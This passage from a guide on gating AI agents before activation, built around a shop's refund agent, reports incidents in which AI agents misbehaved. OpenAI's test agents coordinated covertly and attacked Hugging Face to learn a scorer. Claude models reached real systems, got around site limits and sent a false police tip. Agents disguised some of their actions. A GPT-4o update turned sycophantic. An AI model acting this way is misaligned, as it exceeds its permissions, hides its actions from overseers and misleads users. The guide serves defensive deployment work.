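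- **The shop changed something.** Staff restore the certified version. If they can't, the agent goes to drafts only.
- **The supplier changed the model.** The agent goes to drafts only until the new version has passed the gate.
- **A tester or customer finds a critical or high defect, or a new class of attack appears.** The affected permission goes at once. If the shop can't tell which permission that is, the agent stops completely.

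Reduced permissions provide most of the benefit of a grace period because customers still get answers, and the inconvenience reminds staff to finish the retest. But the draft-only version also has live access. Although it can't send anything, it reads names and addresses, which puts it at the standard level. The shop therefore certifies it in the same round of tests and gives it 180 days, so that both certificates don't expire on the same morning.

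### The refund agent's certificate

Suppose the fixed agent completes its wider test suite on 7 January 2027 with both blockers closed, and the head of finance signs four days later. The certificate's 90 days run from the end of testing, so that a delay in signing doesn't postpone the expiry date.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Agent | Refund agent, version 1.3, with a hash of its code, instructions, tools, limits and data sources |
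| Model | The supplier's dated version, with the baseline for the daily check |
| Level | Standard |
| Scope | Refunds of up to $200, only to the card used for the purchase |
| End of testing | 7 January 2027 |
| Expiry | 7 April 2027, or earlier after any change on the list |
| Open defects | Wrong return period (medium), due 6 February; rude replies (low), due 7 April |
| After expiry | The draft-only version takes over |

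Correcting the return period means editing the agent's instructions, which would normally end the certificate. But the shop has listed that repair in its change plan, so version 1.4 can go live in January if it passes the automated tests. Its certificate will also expire on 7 April. The full retest takes about two weeks, and the shop books the tester for the second week of March.

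## Enforcing the block at activation

The system that hands out keys has to check the agent's signed certificate first and refuse if anything is missing or out of date. Otherwise, a developer could paste a working payment key into an uncertified version of the refund agent, and that version could send money despite the blocking rule.

### From test results to a refusal

When the red team's attacks have finished, the test system writes the results to a file and signs a hash of the file with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the results came from the test system and that nobody has edited them. The signature doesn't show that the tests were any good. It is worthless if the developers can use the private key, so the shop keeps the key on a machine they can't log in to. The head of finance signs the certificate with a different key.

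The signed results and the certificate go into a registry with one entry for each agent version. Each entry also contains the hash of everything the shop controls in that version, so an altered version has no entry.

Open defects need a separate, current list because a certificate lists only the defects known when it was signed. The refund agent's certificate, signed on 11 January, lists two minor defects. It will still list only those two if, on 20 January, a tester finds a way to steal money.

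The last part is the credential service. A credential is a secret, such as a key or token, that a tool requires before it will act. The service runs this check each time the agent requests one:

```
request_credential(agent, permission):
    fingerprint = hash of the agent, from the hosting platform
    entry = registry entry for fingerprint
    if there is no entry:                               refuse
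    if a signature is missing or invalid:               refuse
    if permission is outside the certificate's scope:   refuse
    if the certificate has expired:                     refuse
    if required test results are missing:               refuse
    if the current defect list is unavailable:          refuse
    if the blocking rule finds a blocker in the list:   refuse
    otherwise: issue a credential that lasts 15 minutes
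    (log every decision, with the reason)
```

The hash must come from the platform that starts the agent. If the agent reported its own hash, a modified version could report an approved one.

Here is what happens to several requests from the refund agent:

| Request | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.3 requests the refund tool on 9 January | Refuse | The head of finance hasn't signed yet |
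| Version 1.3 requests it again on 12 January | Issue | Every condition holds |
| Version 1.3 requests access to suppliers' bank details | Refuse | The certificate doesn't cover that permission |
| A manager adds a line about goodwill refunds and restarts the agent | Refuse | The new hash has no registry entry |
| Version 1.3 renews its credential on 20 January, just after a tester logs a critical defect | Refuse | The current list contains a blocker |
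| Version 1.3 requests the refund tool on 8 April | Refuse | The certificate expired on 7 April |

Because each credential lasts only 15 minutes, the agent has to keep passing the check while it works. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber security agency, recommends short-lived credentials over long-lived ones in changes to its Information Security Manual. For the refund agent, the credential's lifetime limits the loss after somebody logs a defect. At 30 refunds an hour, an attacker could take about $1,500 before a 15-minute credential expired, or $48,000 with a permanent key that nobody cancelled until morning.

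Because the gate refuses whenever evidence is missing, a registry crash stops even a safe agent within 15 minutes, and employees then have to issue refunds by hand. Letting the agent continue when the registry doesn't answer would avoid this, but anyone who could crash the registry could then also switch off the gate.

### Pipeline, platform or credential service

An organisation can put the check in the build pipeline (the automated steps that test and release software), on the platform that hosts the agent, or in the credential service.

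Confident AI sells a pipeline gate in which a single command checks the agent's latest red-team assessment against a central policy and stops the release unless the whole policy passes. If the red-team program crashes and uploads nothing, the gate records that it has no data and fails the release. A pipeline that checked only whether the red-team program reported an error could treat a skipped test as a pass. The security team maintains the policy and can tighten the requirement for hundreds of agents with one edit.

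The policy still needs a good rule. Under Confident AI's example threshold, a 90% pass rate, the refund agent would have passed with a critical defect still open.

Microsoft describes a gate on its Foundry hosting platform. Administrators can make red teaming a condition of deployment, and a compliance page lists agents that haven't passed the required scans. The page helps find agents that were missed, but an agent on the list may already be running.

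| Where the check runs | Example | Status | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build pipeline | Confident AI's gate | On sale | Settings changed after release, new defects, and agents that never go through the pipeline |
| Hosting platform | Microsoft's Foundry | On sale | Agents that run somewhere else |
| Hosting platform | Tuan and Sanyal's Trust Certificate gate | Proposed design | Agents in staging and development, where the gate is off |
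| Credential service | The shop's check | Short-lived credentials are in use, but the link to a red-team certificate is the shop's own design | Old permanent keys, employees' logins, and actions that need no credential |

Tuan and Sanyal want their gate to run in the infrastructure beneath the agent so that the agent's own code can't bypass it. The same principle applies to a pipeline. If the team building the agent can edit the file that contains the gate, it can remove the gate before a launch.

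The credential service is the best place for the hard gate because the refund agent can't pay anyone without a credential, wherever it runs. The pipeline check is still useful because developers would rather learn about a missing test early than when the agent fails to start.

### Tools and agents the gate doesn't know about

If a developer gives the certified agent a new tool, the hash changes and the agent loses its credentials at the next renewal. But some agents load tools from an outside supplier's server, and the supplier can change what a tool does without changing anything at the shop. The shop should therefore require a separate credential for each tool and fix the version of every tool it doesn't run itself. It should also test outside tools before connecting them, as the Australian Signals Directorate advised in July 2026.

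An agent outside the registry is harder to catch. An employee might build one in an afternoon and let it use their own login to the order database, and the credential service would record only a person logging in. According to CyberScoop, the Five Eyes countries' cyber agencies recommend giving each agent its own cryptographically secured identity. That would at least let the shop ban agents from using staff logins.

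Confident AI's gate has a related weakness, because a policy has no effect on a project until someone assigns the project to it. A pipeline that runs the gate without a policy gets an error, which is the safe result, but a pipeline without the gate gets no warning. Confident AI suggests assigning the policy in the same code that creates the project.

The shop can also look for unregistered agents by checking its refunds. The payment company records every refund, and the credential service records every credential it issues. Each morning the bookkeeper checks the refunds against the credential records and the list of refunds that employees issued by hand. A refund that matches neither came through a route that the gate doesn't cover, and the shop should then cancel the key that made it possible.

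### Emergency overrides

Sometimes the shop will have a good reason to bypass the check for a few hours. Suppose the registry crashes on the Monday after a sale, with 600 customers waiting for replies. The agent was certified that morning and hasn't changed since, but the credential service can't confirm this.

An override is permission to issue credentials without the full check. It is different from a waiver, in which a named person accepts a known defect before activation. An override should deal with a failure of the gate itself, so the shop limits it as follows:

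- Two people approve it, and neither belongs to the building team.
- It covers one permission for one version, which must have passed the last complete check.
- It ends after four hours without anyone having to switch it off.
- It is never available if anyone knows of an open blocker.

At the normal speed, four hours would put $24,000 at risk. Lowering the refund limit to $50 for those four hours would reduce this to $6,000 and still let the agent handle many of the waiting customers.

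The service logs who approved the override, their reason and everything the agent did under it. Neither the agent nor the people who requested the override should be able to edit this log. CyberScoop reports that the Five Eyes guidance lists deleted audit trails among the possible consequences of an agent's failure. The head of finance reads the log the next working day. A third override in a month probably means the registry needs repair or people are using overrides to avoid retests.

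### Why the gate can't wait for public release

Tuan and Sanyal's gate operates in production but not in staging or development. This lets developers try out unfinished agents, but it is risky because agents under test can sometimes reach real systems. OpenAI and Anthropic both reported such cases in 2026.

#### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt examined the records for the evaluator METR and the safety lab Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how the test's automatic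 scorer worked.

The model behind most of the attack was a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, so a gate at public release would never have applied to it.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the protections on its public products did not extend to this evaluation. In a test that OpenAI built afterwards, adding ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software could make the model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure. OpenAI also had a monitor for its models' written reasoning but wasn't running it on these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring using what it learned from the incident.

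An alert might not have been enough anyway. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June. Staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board, but decided the evaluation didn't need to stop.

In late May, an OpenAI team noticed that an agent was reaching the internet without permission. In early July, after an outage, OpenAI repaired the affected system and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations. The leaders handling the outage didn't know about the message board or understand its significance. OpenAI had in effect reactivated the agents with a serious defect unresolved. A shared defect list that blocks restarts could have prevented this if someone had logged the finding in May and rated it severe enough.

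#### Anthropic's tests and internal use

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. The instructions told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a testing partner had left the connection open by mistake. OpenAI disclosed a similar mistake at Irregular, one of its testing partners.

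One of the four cases happened in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't identify it until August. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for other cases and found none as serious. Checking the network connection before each test would have taken far less work than this search, and might have prevented all four cases.

In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported further cases, some involving websites run by US government agencies. Claude had submitted a sensitive form on a real website and worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic describes the real-world impact as minimal and says it notified each agency. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has since cut live web access for internal evaluations.

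Some of these cases came from Anthropic's everyday internal use of Claude, so a gate that covered only tests and public releases would have missed them. Under the definition of activation used here, an internal agent with access to real websites is already active.

*Safe, as They See It* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's commentary, describes a case that a credential check couldn't have stopped. Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up and performing example tasks on random web pages when it sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved killing. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts and making purchases, among other things, but did not mention submitting forms. The police form accepted anonymous tips, so the agent needed no credential. A list of permitted websites would have stopped it, because it also blocks sites that nobody thought to prohibit.

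### A gate for test environments

A test environment can't require the agent to have a certificate, because the agent is there to earn one. The gate has to check the environment instead.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments* (November 2026) tells organisations to work out in advance how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access. They should limit its permissions, give it short-lived credentials that they can quickly revoke, and rehearse an emergency shutdown. The guidance also warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. It is mainly for high-risk tests, such as those that measure a model's hacking ability with its safeguards reduced.

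Combining this guidance with the incidents gives a short list of conditions for starting a test:

| Condition | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Someone has confirmed that the environment has no unintended route to the internet | A partner's open connection led to Anthropic's four incidents |
| No credential in the test works on a live system | A leaked test credential is then useless elsewhere |
| A monitor is running and can stop the test | OpenAI's monitor didn't cover its evaluation |
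| No serious finding about the environment is open | OpenAI restarted its tests without resolving the earlier warnings |
| Every task has a solution | Agents with impossible tasks may look for ways around the rules |
| A named person can stop the test and has practised doing so | OpenAI's staff let the test continue after the June alert |

OpenAI's figures support including the condition about solvable tasks in a security check. Its models had never solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks (22%), and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic asks testing partners to confirm that each task is solvable and to verify the environment's configuration before every evaluation.

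OpenAI also now expects staff to pause any activity that triggers one of the most severe alerts, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This follows the same principle as refusing a credential when evidence is missing, and it is much safer than the June arrangement, in which the evaluation continued unless somebody decided to stop it.

Testing the most a model can do requires removing the safeguards that would make it refuse, which is why OpenAI and Anthropic ran these evaluations without them. Many researchers would object to strict controls for the same reason. Their objection is sound for safeguards that change the model's behaviour, but much weaker for a closed network, where the model can still try anything inside the environment. The few tests that need internet access also need live monitoring and a person ready to intervene.

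Pausing tests also delays results that help people judge how dangerous a model is. The UK's AI Security Institute explains in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after an incident it reported in August. It resumed most of its evaluation work around the start of October, after tightening internet access, adding live monitoring and reconsidering how it designs its tests. A gate that checks the environment before each test should make such long pauses less common.

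The shop needs a much smaller version. Its test copy of the refund agent uses a fake payment tool and a mail server that can't send anything outside the shop. Before each round, the tester tries to send a real refund and a real email from the test copy, and the attacks begin only if both fail. The shop also follows the Australian manual's advice never to share credentials between testing and production.

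### Signed evidence from a running agent

The credential check establishes which agent the shop approved, but someone who controls the hosting platform could report that agent's hash and start a different one. Ordinary logs can be unreliable too. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had successfully disguised some of their actions in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, although always on a small scale.

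A new standard, TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence), is meant to provide stronger proof. The security company OPAQUE developed it with support from AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute, and the Linux Foundation announced in August 2026 that it would govern the specification. *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* (Poireault, 2026) describes a signed record of the software that ran, the computing environment, the policies applied, the kinds of data involved and the tools the agent used. The signature relies on security features in the processor. An AMD feature, for example, encrypts the virtual machine's memory so that even the cloud provider's administrators can't read it.

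TRACE builds on an existing internet standard with three roles. At the shop, the machine running the agent would produce the evidence, a verifier would check it, and the credential service would rely on the verifier's result. The service could then refuse a credential if the running software didn't match the registry. After an incident, the shop could also establish which policies and tools had been in use without relying on the agent's account.

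A TRACE record doesn't show whether the agent behaved well. If a customer's email tricks an approved agent into paying a stranger, TRACE can still produce a valid record of it. TRACE also can't cover a model running on the supplier's machines unless the supplier produces records too.

OPAQUE cites the Hugging Face incident as a reason to adopt TRACE, the kind of technology it sells. It argues, correctly, that written policies and sandbox settings don't prove which controls stayed in force. But OpenAI's main failures were missing monitoring and a poor decision to continue, and a signed record would have documented those failures without preventing them.

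The specification and working code are available, and the reference library had nearly 135,000 downloads in its first ten weeks. Automated systems often download the same library repeatedly, so we can't tell from this figure how many organisations use TRACE with live agents. For the shop, a hosting platform that calculates the hash at start-up is probably enough for now. A bank that runs payment agents on another company's servers has a better reason to pay for proof from the hardware.

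## Holding the gate when a launch date is near

The credential service rejects any agent without a valid certificate, but people write the records it checks. A team that wants to launch can get its agent through without tampering with the service by testing less, lowering a grade or changing the rule.

Suppose the shop has promised customers faster refunds from Tuesday 29 December, when people start returning unwanted Christmas presents. In mid-December the refund agent still has a serious unresolved defect. The gate can then fail without anyone being dishonest, if several people each settle one doubtful question in favour of the launch.

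### Five ways around a gate

| What happens | Example at the shop | Record that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter testing | The 40 hours of human testing become 12 | Planned and actual hours and attempts, logged by the tester |
| Narrower scope | Someone moves the attachment tests to "phase two" | Dated versions of the coverage table, with a reason for each removed cell |
| Downgraded findings | A critical defect becomes high two days before launch | Every change of grade, with the time, the name and the reason |
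| Repeated waivers | A two-week waiver is in its fifth renewal | A register of waivers sorted by defect |
| A changed threshold | The limit of ten medium defects becomes 15 | The rule's version history next to the date of the first test result |

Shorter testing is the easiest of these to miss, because skipped tests produce no failures. If testers make 100 attempts in a cell instead of 299 and none succeeds, the upper bound on the success rate rises from 1% to 3%, yet the summary still reads "no successful attacks". The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some testers only days to assess new models, whereas a tester of GPT-4 had six months.

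The shop can honestly narrow the scope of its tests. For example, it can drop the attachment tests if the agent no longer reads attachments. Whenever it removes a cell from the coverage table, it should also remove the matching permission from the agent.

Downgrades need more careful reading because the shop lets the higher grade stand until somebody settles a dispute, so most changes of grade will be downwards even in a quiet month. The useful comparison is between the last week before a launch and an ordinary week. Waivers can also look less frequent than they are if the register lists them by agent version, because waivers for versions 1.2 and 1.3 may cover the same defect.

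Anthropic publishes a record of this kind for its own safety goals. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* keeps the original wording of old goals, their target dates and the reason each one was removed from the list. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic set a goal of finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty combined. The target date was 1 January 2027, and the log lists the goal as completed on 6 October 2026. Readers can't verify the result from the log, but they can see whether the goal became easier along the way.

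### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, although some of its expert testers had reservations. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a frank account of the decision.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One rewarded the model during training for responses that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

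Before the launch, OpenAI's automated evaluations of the model generally looked good. People also seemed to like the model in an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares the results. But some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. They didn't name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style.

OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. The evaluations that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, and OpenAI used its hallucination and deception evaluations mainly to track progress. It went ahead with the launch because of positive signals from users, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

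The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and it changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

In this case, the testers' unease never became a finding, so nobody had to downgrade one. The favourable evidence was also weaker than it looked. People tend to like flattery, so the defect that the A/B test needed to catch was likely to raise the update's score. The refund agent could similarly raise customer satisfaction scores by paying everyone who asked.

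The case is evidence that good numbers can outweigh expert judgement. It is only indirect evidence about launch pressure, because OpenAI's account doesn't mention a deadline.

OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch. It also committed to blocking launches based on qualitative signals, even when A/B tests look good. Outsiders can check whether it keeps these commitments only if OpenAI reports the launches it blocks.

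The shop can let any tester log a "hold" with a one-sentence reason, which gives even a vague objection some force. The blocking rule treats a hold, like any ungraded finding, as an open high defect, so the agent waits while somebody investigates. A nervous tester could hold up every launch, so the head of finance has two working days to decide, as in a dispute over a grade, and the tester gets the answer in writing.

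### The resignation of OpenAI's safety-report lead

David Robinson led the writing of safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches and resigned after three and a half years at the company. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he argued in The Atlantic on 3 October that AI companies aren't being "nearly careful enough". He wrote that OpenAI rushes from one launch to the next, leaving too little room for care, and he wants safety work to be as rigorous as it is at a nuclear plant.

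He mainly criticized "iterative deployment", OpenAI's name for releasing a system, looking for problems and improving the safeguards in response. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns* (2026) quotes him as writing that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that these failures grow in scale as the systems become more capable.

OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. It had also recently slowed down, although reports differ on what it slowed. KOGO's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026) refers to a delayed model release, while The News International refers to a pause in training.

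Robinson's essay is one person's account, but he worked on the evidence for a dozen launches. His complaint is about the company's routine, so a single delay doesn't answer it. He also blames the culture rather than a missing rule. If he is right, a gate needs people who will read its records and act on them even when that is unwelcome.

### What leading developers commit to

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other developers each publish a framework for deciding whether a model is safe enough to release. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares 12 of them. These frameworks deal with severe risks such as biological weapons, so they would not catch a misdirected refund. They are still useful to the shop as examples of what companies will promise when billions of dollars depend on a launch.

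| Framework | What would stop a release | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | A judgement that the risks are too high, or one of two situations involving competitors | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| OpenAI, version 2, April 2025 | Dangerous capabilities without sufficient safeguards | OpenAI's leadership, on the advice of its Safety Advisory Group |
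| Google DeepMind, version 3.1, April 2026 | No approved safety case, which is a documented argument that the risk is acceptable | An internal governance body |

None of these is a hard gate in the sense used here, because people inside the company judge whether each condition holds.

#### Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* used to be closer to a hard gate. The May 2025 version allowed deployment only if the model's capabilities were far enough below set thresholds or Anthropic had put the required safeguards in place.

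Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. The current version separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic says it can't commit to the industry-wide measures alone. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

Anthropic's main safety document is now a Risk Report, which has to explain whether the benefits of the company's models justify their risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the report is adequate and whether deployment can go ahead. Anthropic publishes a report every three to six months rather than with each release, but when it deploys a significantly more capable model, it also publishes an analysis of that model.

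Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment in two situations, both of which involve "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automating AI research:

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
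- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then delay until its own protections are at least as good.

The most likely situation lies between these two, with several developers close together and some of them careless. The policy does not promise a delay in that case, although Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause.

Anthropic revised the threshold in April and July 2026 and admits that it has been hard to define. The July revision excluded the case in which AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors keep overall progress level. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models. This weakens any suspicion that it moved the threshold to avoid crossing it. A day earlier, its system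 card had stated that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the one to investors is about the company's rate of progress and the one in the system card is about a single model.

#### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks capabilities that could lead to severe harm. The Safety Advisory Group reviews reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards, assesses the remaining risk and advises OpenAI's leadership on whether to deploy. Because the leadership makes the decision, the process is closer to an advisory review than to a gate.

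The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework loosened some requirements. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would previously not release a model above "medium" risk but would now consider releasing a "high" one with appropriate safeguards. The old limit applied to the risk left after safeguards, so the change is smaller than it sounds. OpenAI also moved political persuasion out of the framework and into its terms of service.

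A critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, finds the new structure more sensible and welcomes its attention to models that OpenAI uses internally. But it concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it doesn't state how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. The shop's requirement of 299 attempts per cell is crude, but it does specify how sure the shop must be.

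#### Google DeepMind

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. According to the policy tracker ConductAtlas, Google DeepMind can't deploy a model broadly until an internal body has approved its safety case.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has mostly become stricter. In September 2025 Google DeepMind (2025) sharpened the definitions of its critical levels and described how it decides whether a risk is acceptable. Version 3.1 added "tracked" levels in April 2026. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, describes these levels and a higher security standard as improvements, but calls the new governance section thin because the company still relies on its own judgement with little outside accountability.

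#### Which way the commitments moved

| Date | Developer | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI | May adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without them | Looser |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Its security standard no longer has to protect against sophisticated insiders | Looser |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Sharper definitions and explicit decisions about acceptable risk | Tighter |
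| February 2026 | Anthropic | Stops promising to hold its own models to a fixed level of safety whatever rivals do | Looser |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Introduces Risk Reports and a public list of safety goals | Tighter |
| April 2026 | Google DeepMind | Adds tracked capability levels | Tighter |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | Its Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | Tighter |
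| July 2026 | Anthropic | At least 200 employees see the full Risk Report, instead of all with regular clearance | Looser |

The May 2025 change to Anthropic's security standard is the closest example of a threshold moving before a launch. Anthropic first applied the standard eight days later, with Claude Opus 4. It said it made the change because the dangers the standard addresses don't depend much on a few insiders stealing the model. That may well be correct, but such a reason is more convincing when a company gives it months before it has to meet the standard.

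In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI fears that other companies will use the February rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. On balance, it prefers honesty about constraints to promises that a company won't keep. Similarly, a rule with a strict waiver is better for the shop than an absolute rule that people ignore every December.

### Clauses about competitors

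*OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) reports that OpenAI's framework allows it to lower its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune adds that OpenAI would even consider releasing a "critical" model if a rival had released a similar one. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

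Anthropic's version covers the argument that its models add little to a risk that others already impose. If that argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, must both approve the Risk Report. The report must also describe competitors' models and safeguards and the benefits of continuing. Google DeepMind's framework has a milder passage, which ConductAtlas summarises as acknowledging that the company's security measures work fully only if the whole industry adopts them.

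The argument for clauses that let a company relax its safeguards in response to a rival is that a pause by one company may prevent no harm if everybody can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. The danger is that each company will cite the other to justify relaxing its own safeguards. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than its rival would prevent this if every company made and kept the same promise, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has kept its promise.

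The shop has no use for a clause like this. Even if another retailer's agent sends money to strangers, the shop still loses its own money when a thief exploits its agent. The argument applies only when the harm would happen anyway, which is true of few defects in an ordinary business agent.

### Laws that enforce published frameworks

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A developer may change its framework, but must publish any material change and the reason for it within 30 days. The public can therefore see when a developer has materially changed a threshold, although the Act leaves developers to set most of the threshold themselves.

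The law may also enforce a different framework from a company's best-known one. Anthropic keeps separate compliance documents for laws such as SB 53, so breaching its Responsible Scaling Policy doesn't automatically breach the Act. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices fit the California Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In it, the company describes its Preparedness Framework as the foundation and notes that some of its internal practices go beyond the law.

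Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants stronger legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators with access like an employee's. A TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026) adds that government agencies could block the training or deployment of models whose safety had not kept pace with their capabilities. That would be a gate outside the company's control, which none of the three voluntary frameworks provides.

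### Releases that developers held back

In *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top* (Constantin, 2026), Amodei says Anthropic kept a Mythos-class model from the public for four months. According to 新智元's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026), Anthropic finished training the model in February 2026, before its safeguards against cyberattacks were ready. The company gave a small number of partners access for defensive work and opened the model to the public in June.

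This was a partial activation, for a smaller group of users and a specific purpose. Amodei disclosed the sacrifice while answering a critic who had accused Anthropic of caring mainly about winning the race, so he had a reason to stress it. The sequence is still worth copying because the safeguards determined the public release date.

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident prompted the decision. If Anthropic isn't satisfied with its progress by January, it may wait longer.

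Anthropic paused before training, although some headlines described this as a pause in releases. It is easier to say no at that stage because customers aren't yet waiting for a finished model. The shop could have done something similar by settling the design of the refund tool before anyone announced a launch date.

### The case against hard gates

One objection is that every useful agent has some prompt-injection defect. This can be answered by looking at what the agent is permitted to do. Four other objections are about the gate itself.

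**Delay is expensive.** Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. For the shop, suppose the agent would save $600 a day in staff time. Two weeks then cost $8,400. A block is worth that cost when

p × L > C

where p is the chance that the defect causes a loss during the period, L is the size of the loss and C is the cost of the delay. With $48,000 at risk, the block pays for itself if p is above 17.5%. If the most the agent could lose were $5,000, a two-week block would never pay for itself in money alone. This is a good argument for lighter gates at the basic level, but a poor one for removing the gate from an agent that can pay people.

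A delay can also do less harm than people expect. Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research and expects to recover some of the six weeks. Its shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. But one morning's share price is weak evidence, and investors may have been reacting to something else.

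**Gates sometimes block safe agents.** The shop's rule on disputed grades makes this more likely, so the shop has to settle disputes quickly. A false block costs $1,200 if it lasts two days and $8,400 if it lasts two weeks. The shop should record how many of the defects that caused blocks later turn out to be harmless. Otherwise, complaints will be its only evidence of false blocks.

**Employees will use other tools if the agent is blocked.** An employee with 600 unanswered emails may paste them into a personal chatbot that the shop hasn't certified and doesn't log or limit. The morning comparison of refunds with credentials would not reveal this, because the employee still issues each refund by hand. A ban alone is unlikely to work in the busiest week of the year. The shop also needs an approved alternative available the same day, and a version of the agent that only drafts replies would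 meet most of the demand.

**The best of the four objections is that some problems appear only in real use.** OpenAI's evaluations missed the fault in GPT-4o, but the company recognised it within three days of starting the rollout. OpenAI argues that real-world use helps it find subtle problems. Robinson replies that a company that learns this way has accepted regular failures in advance.

Who is right depends mainly on whether the company can undo the failure. OpenAI could restore the old model in a day, though it couldn't take back advice that someone had already followed. The shop can correct a wrong return period but can't get back a refund it paid to a stranger. It can learn about ordinary mistakes by letting the agent draft replies to real emails. It will learn much less about attacks that way, because a thief has little reason to attack an agent that can't pay. The shop therefore still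 needs the red team, even if a month of drafting turns up no problems.

### The refund agent on 29 December

Suppose the shop ran its full test suite early, on version 1.2, hoping to launch on time. The developers have closed the finding about the disclosed address. The finding about the redirected refund is still open because the new instruction failed its retest, and the rebuilt refund tool won't be ready and tested until January.

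As a temporary fix, the agent now stops for the night after 20 refund requests from unfamiliar addresses, and an employee watches refunds during the day. The testers tried to get around the limit and failed, so the reviewers have lowered the defect's severity from critical to high, which makes a waiver possible.

The shop has three options. The agent would save $600 a day, $250 from issuing refunds and $350 from answering emails.

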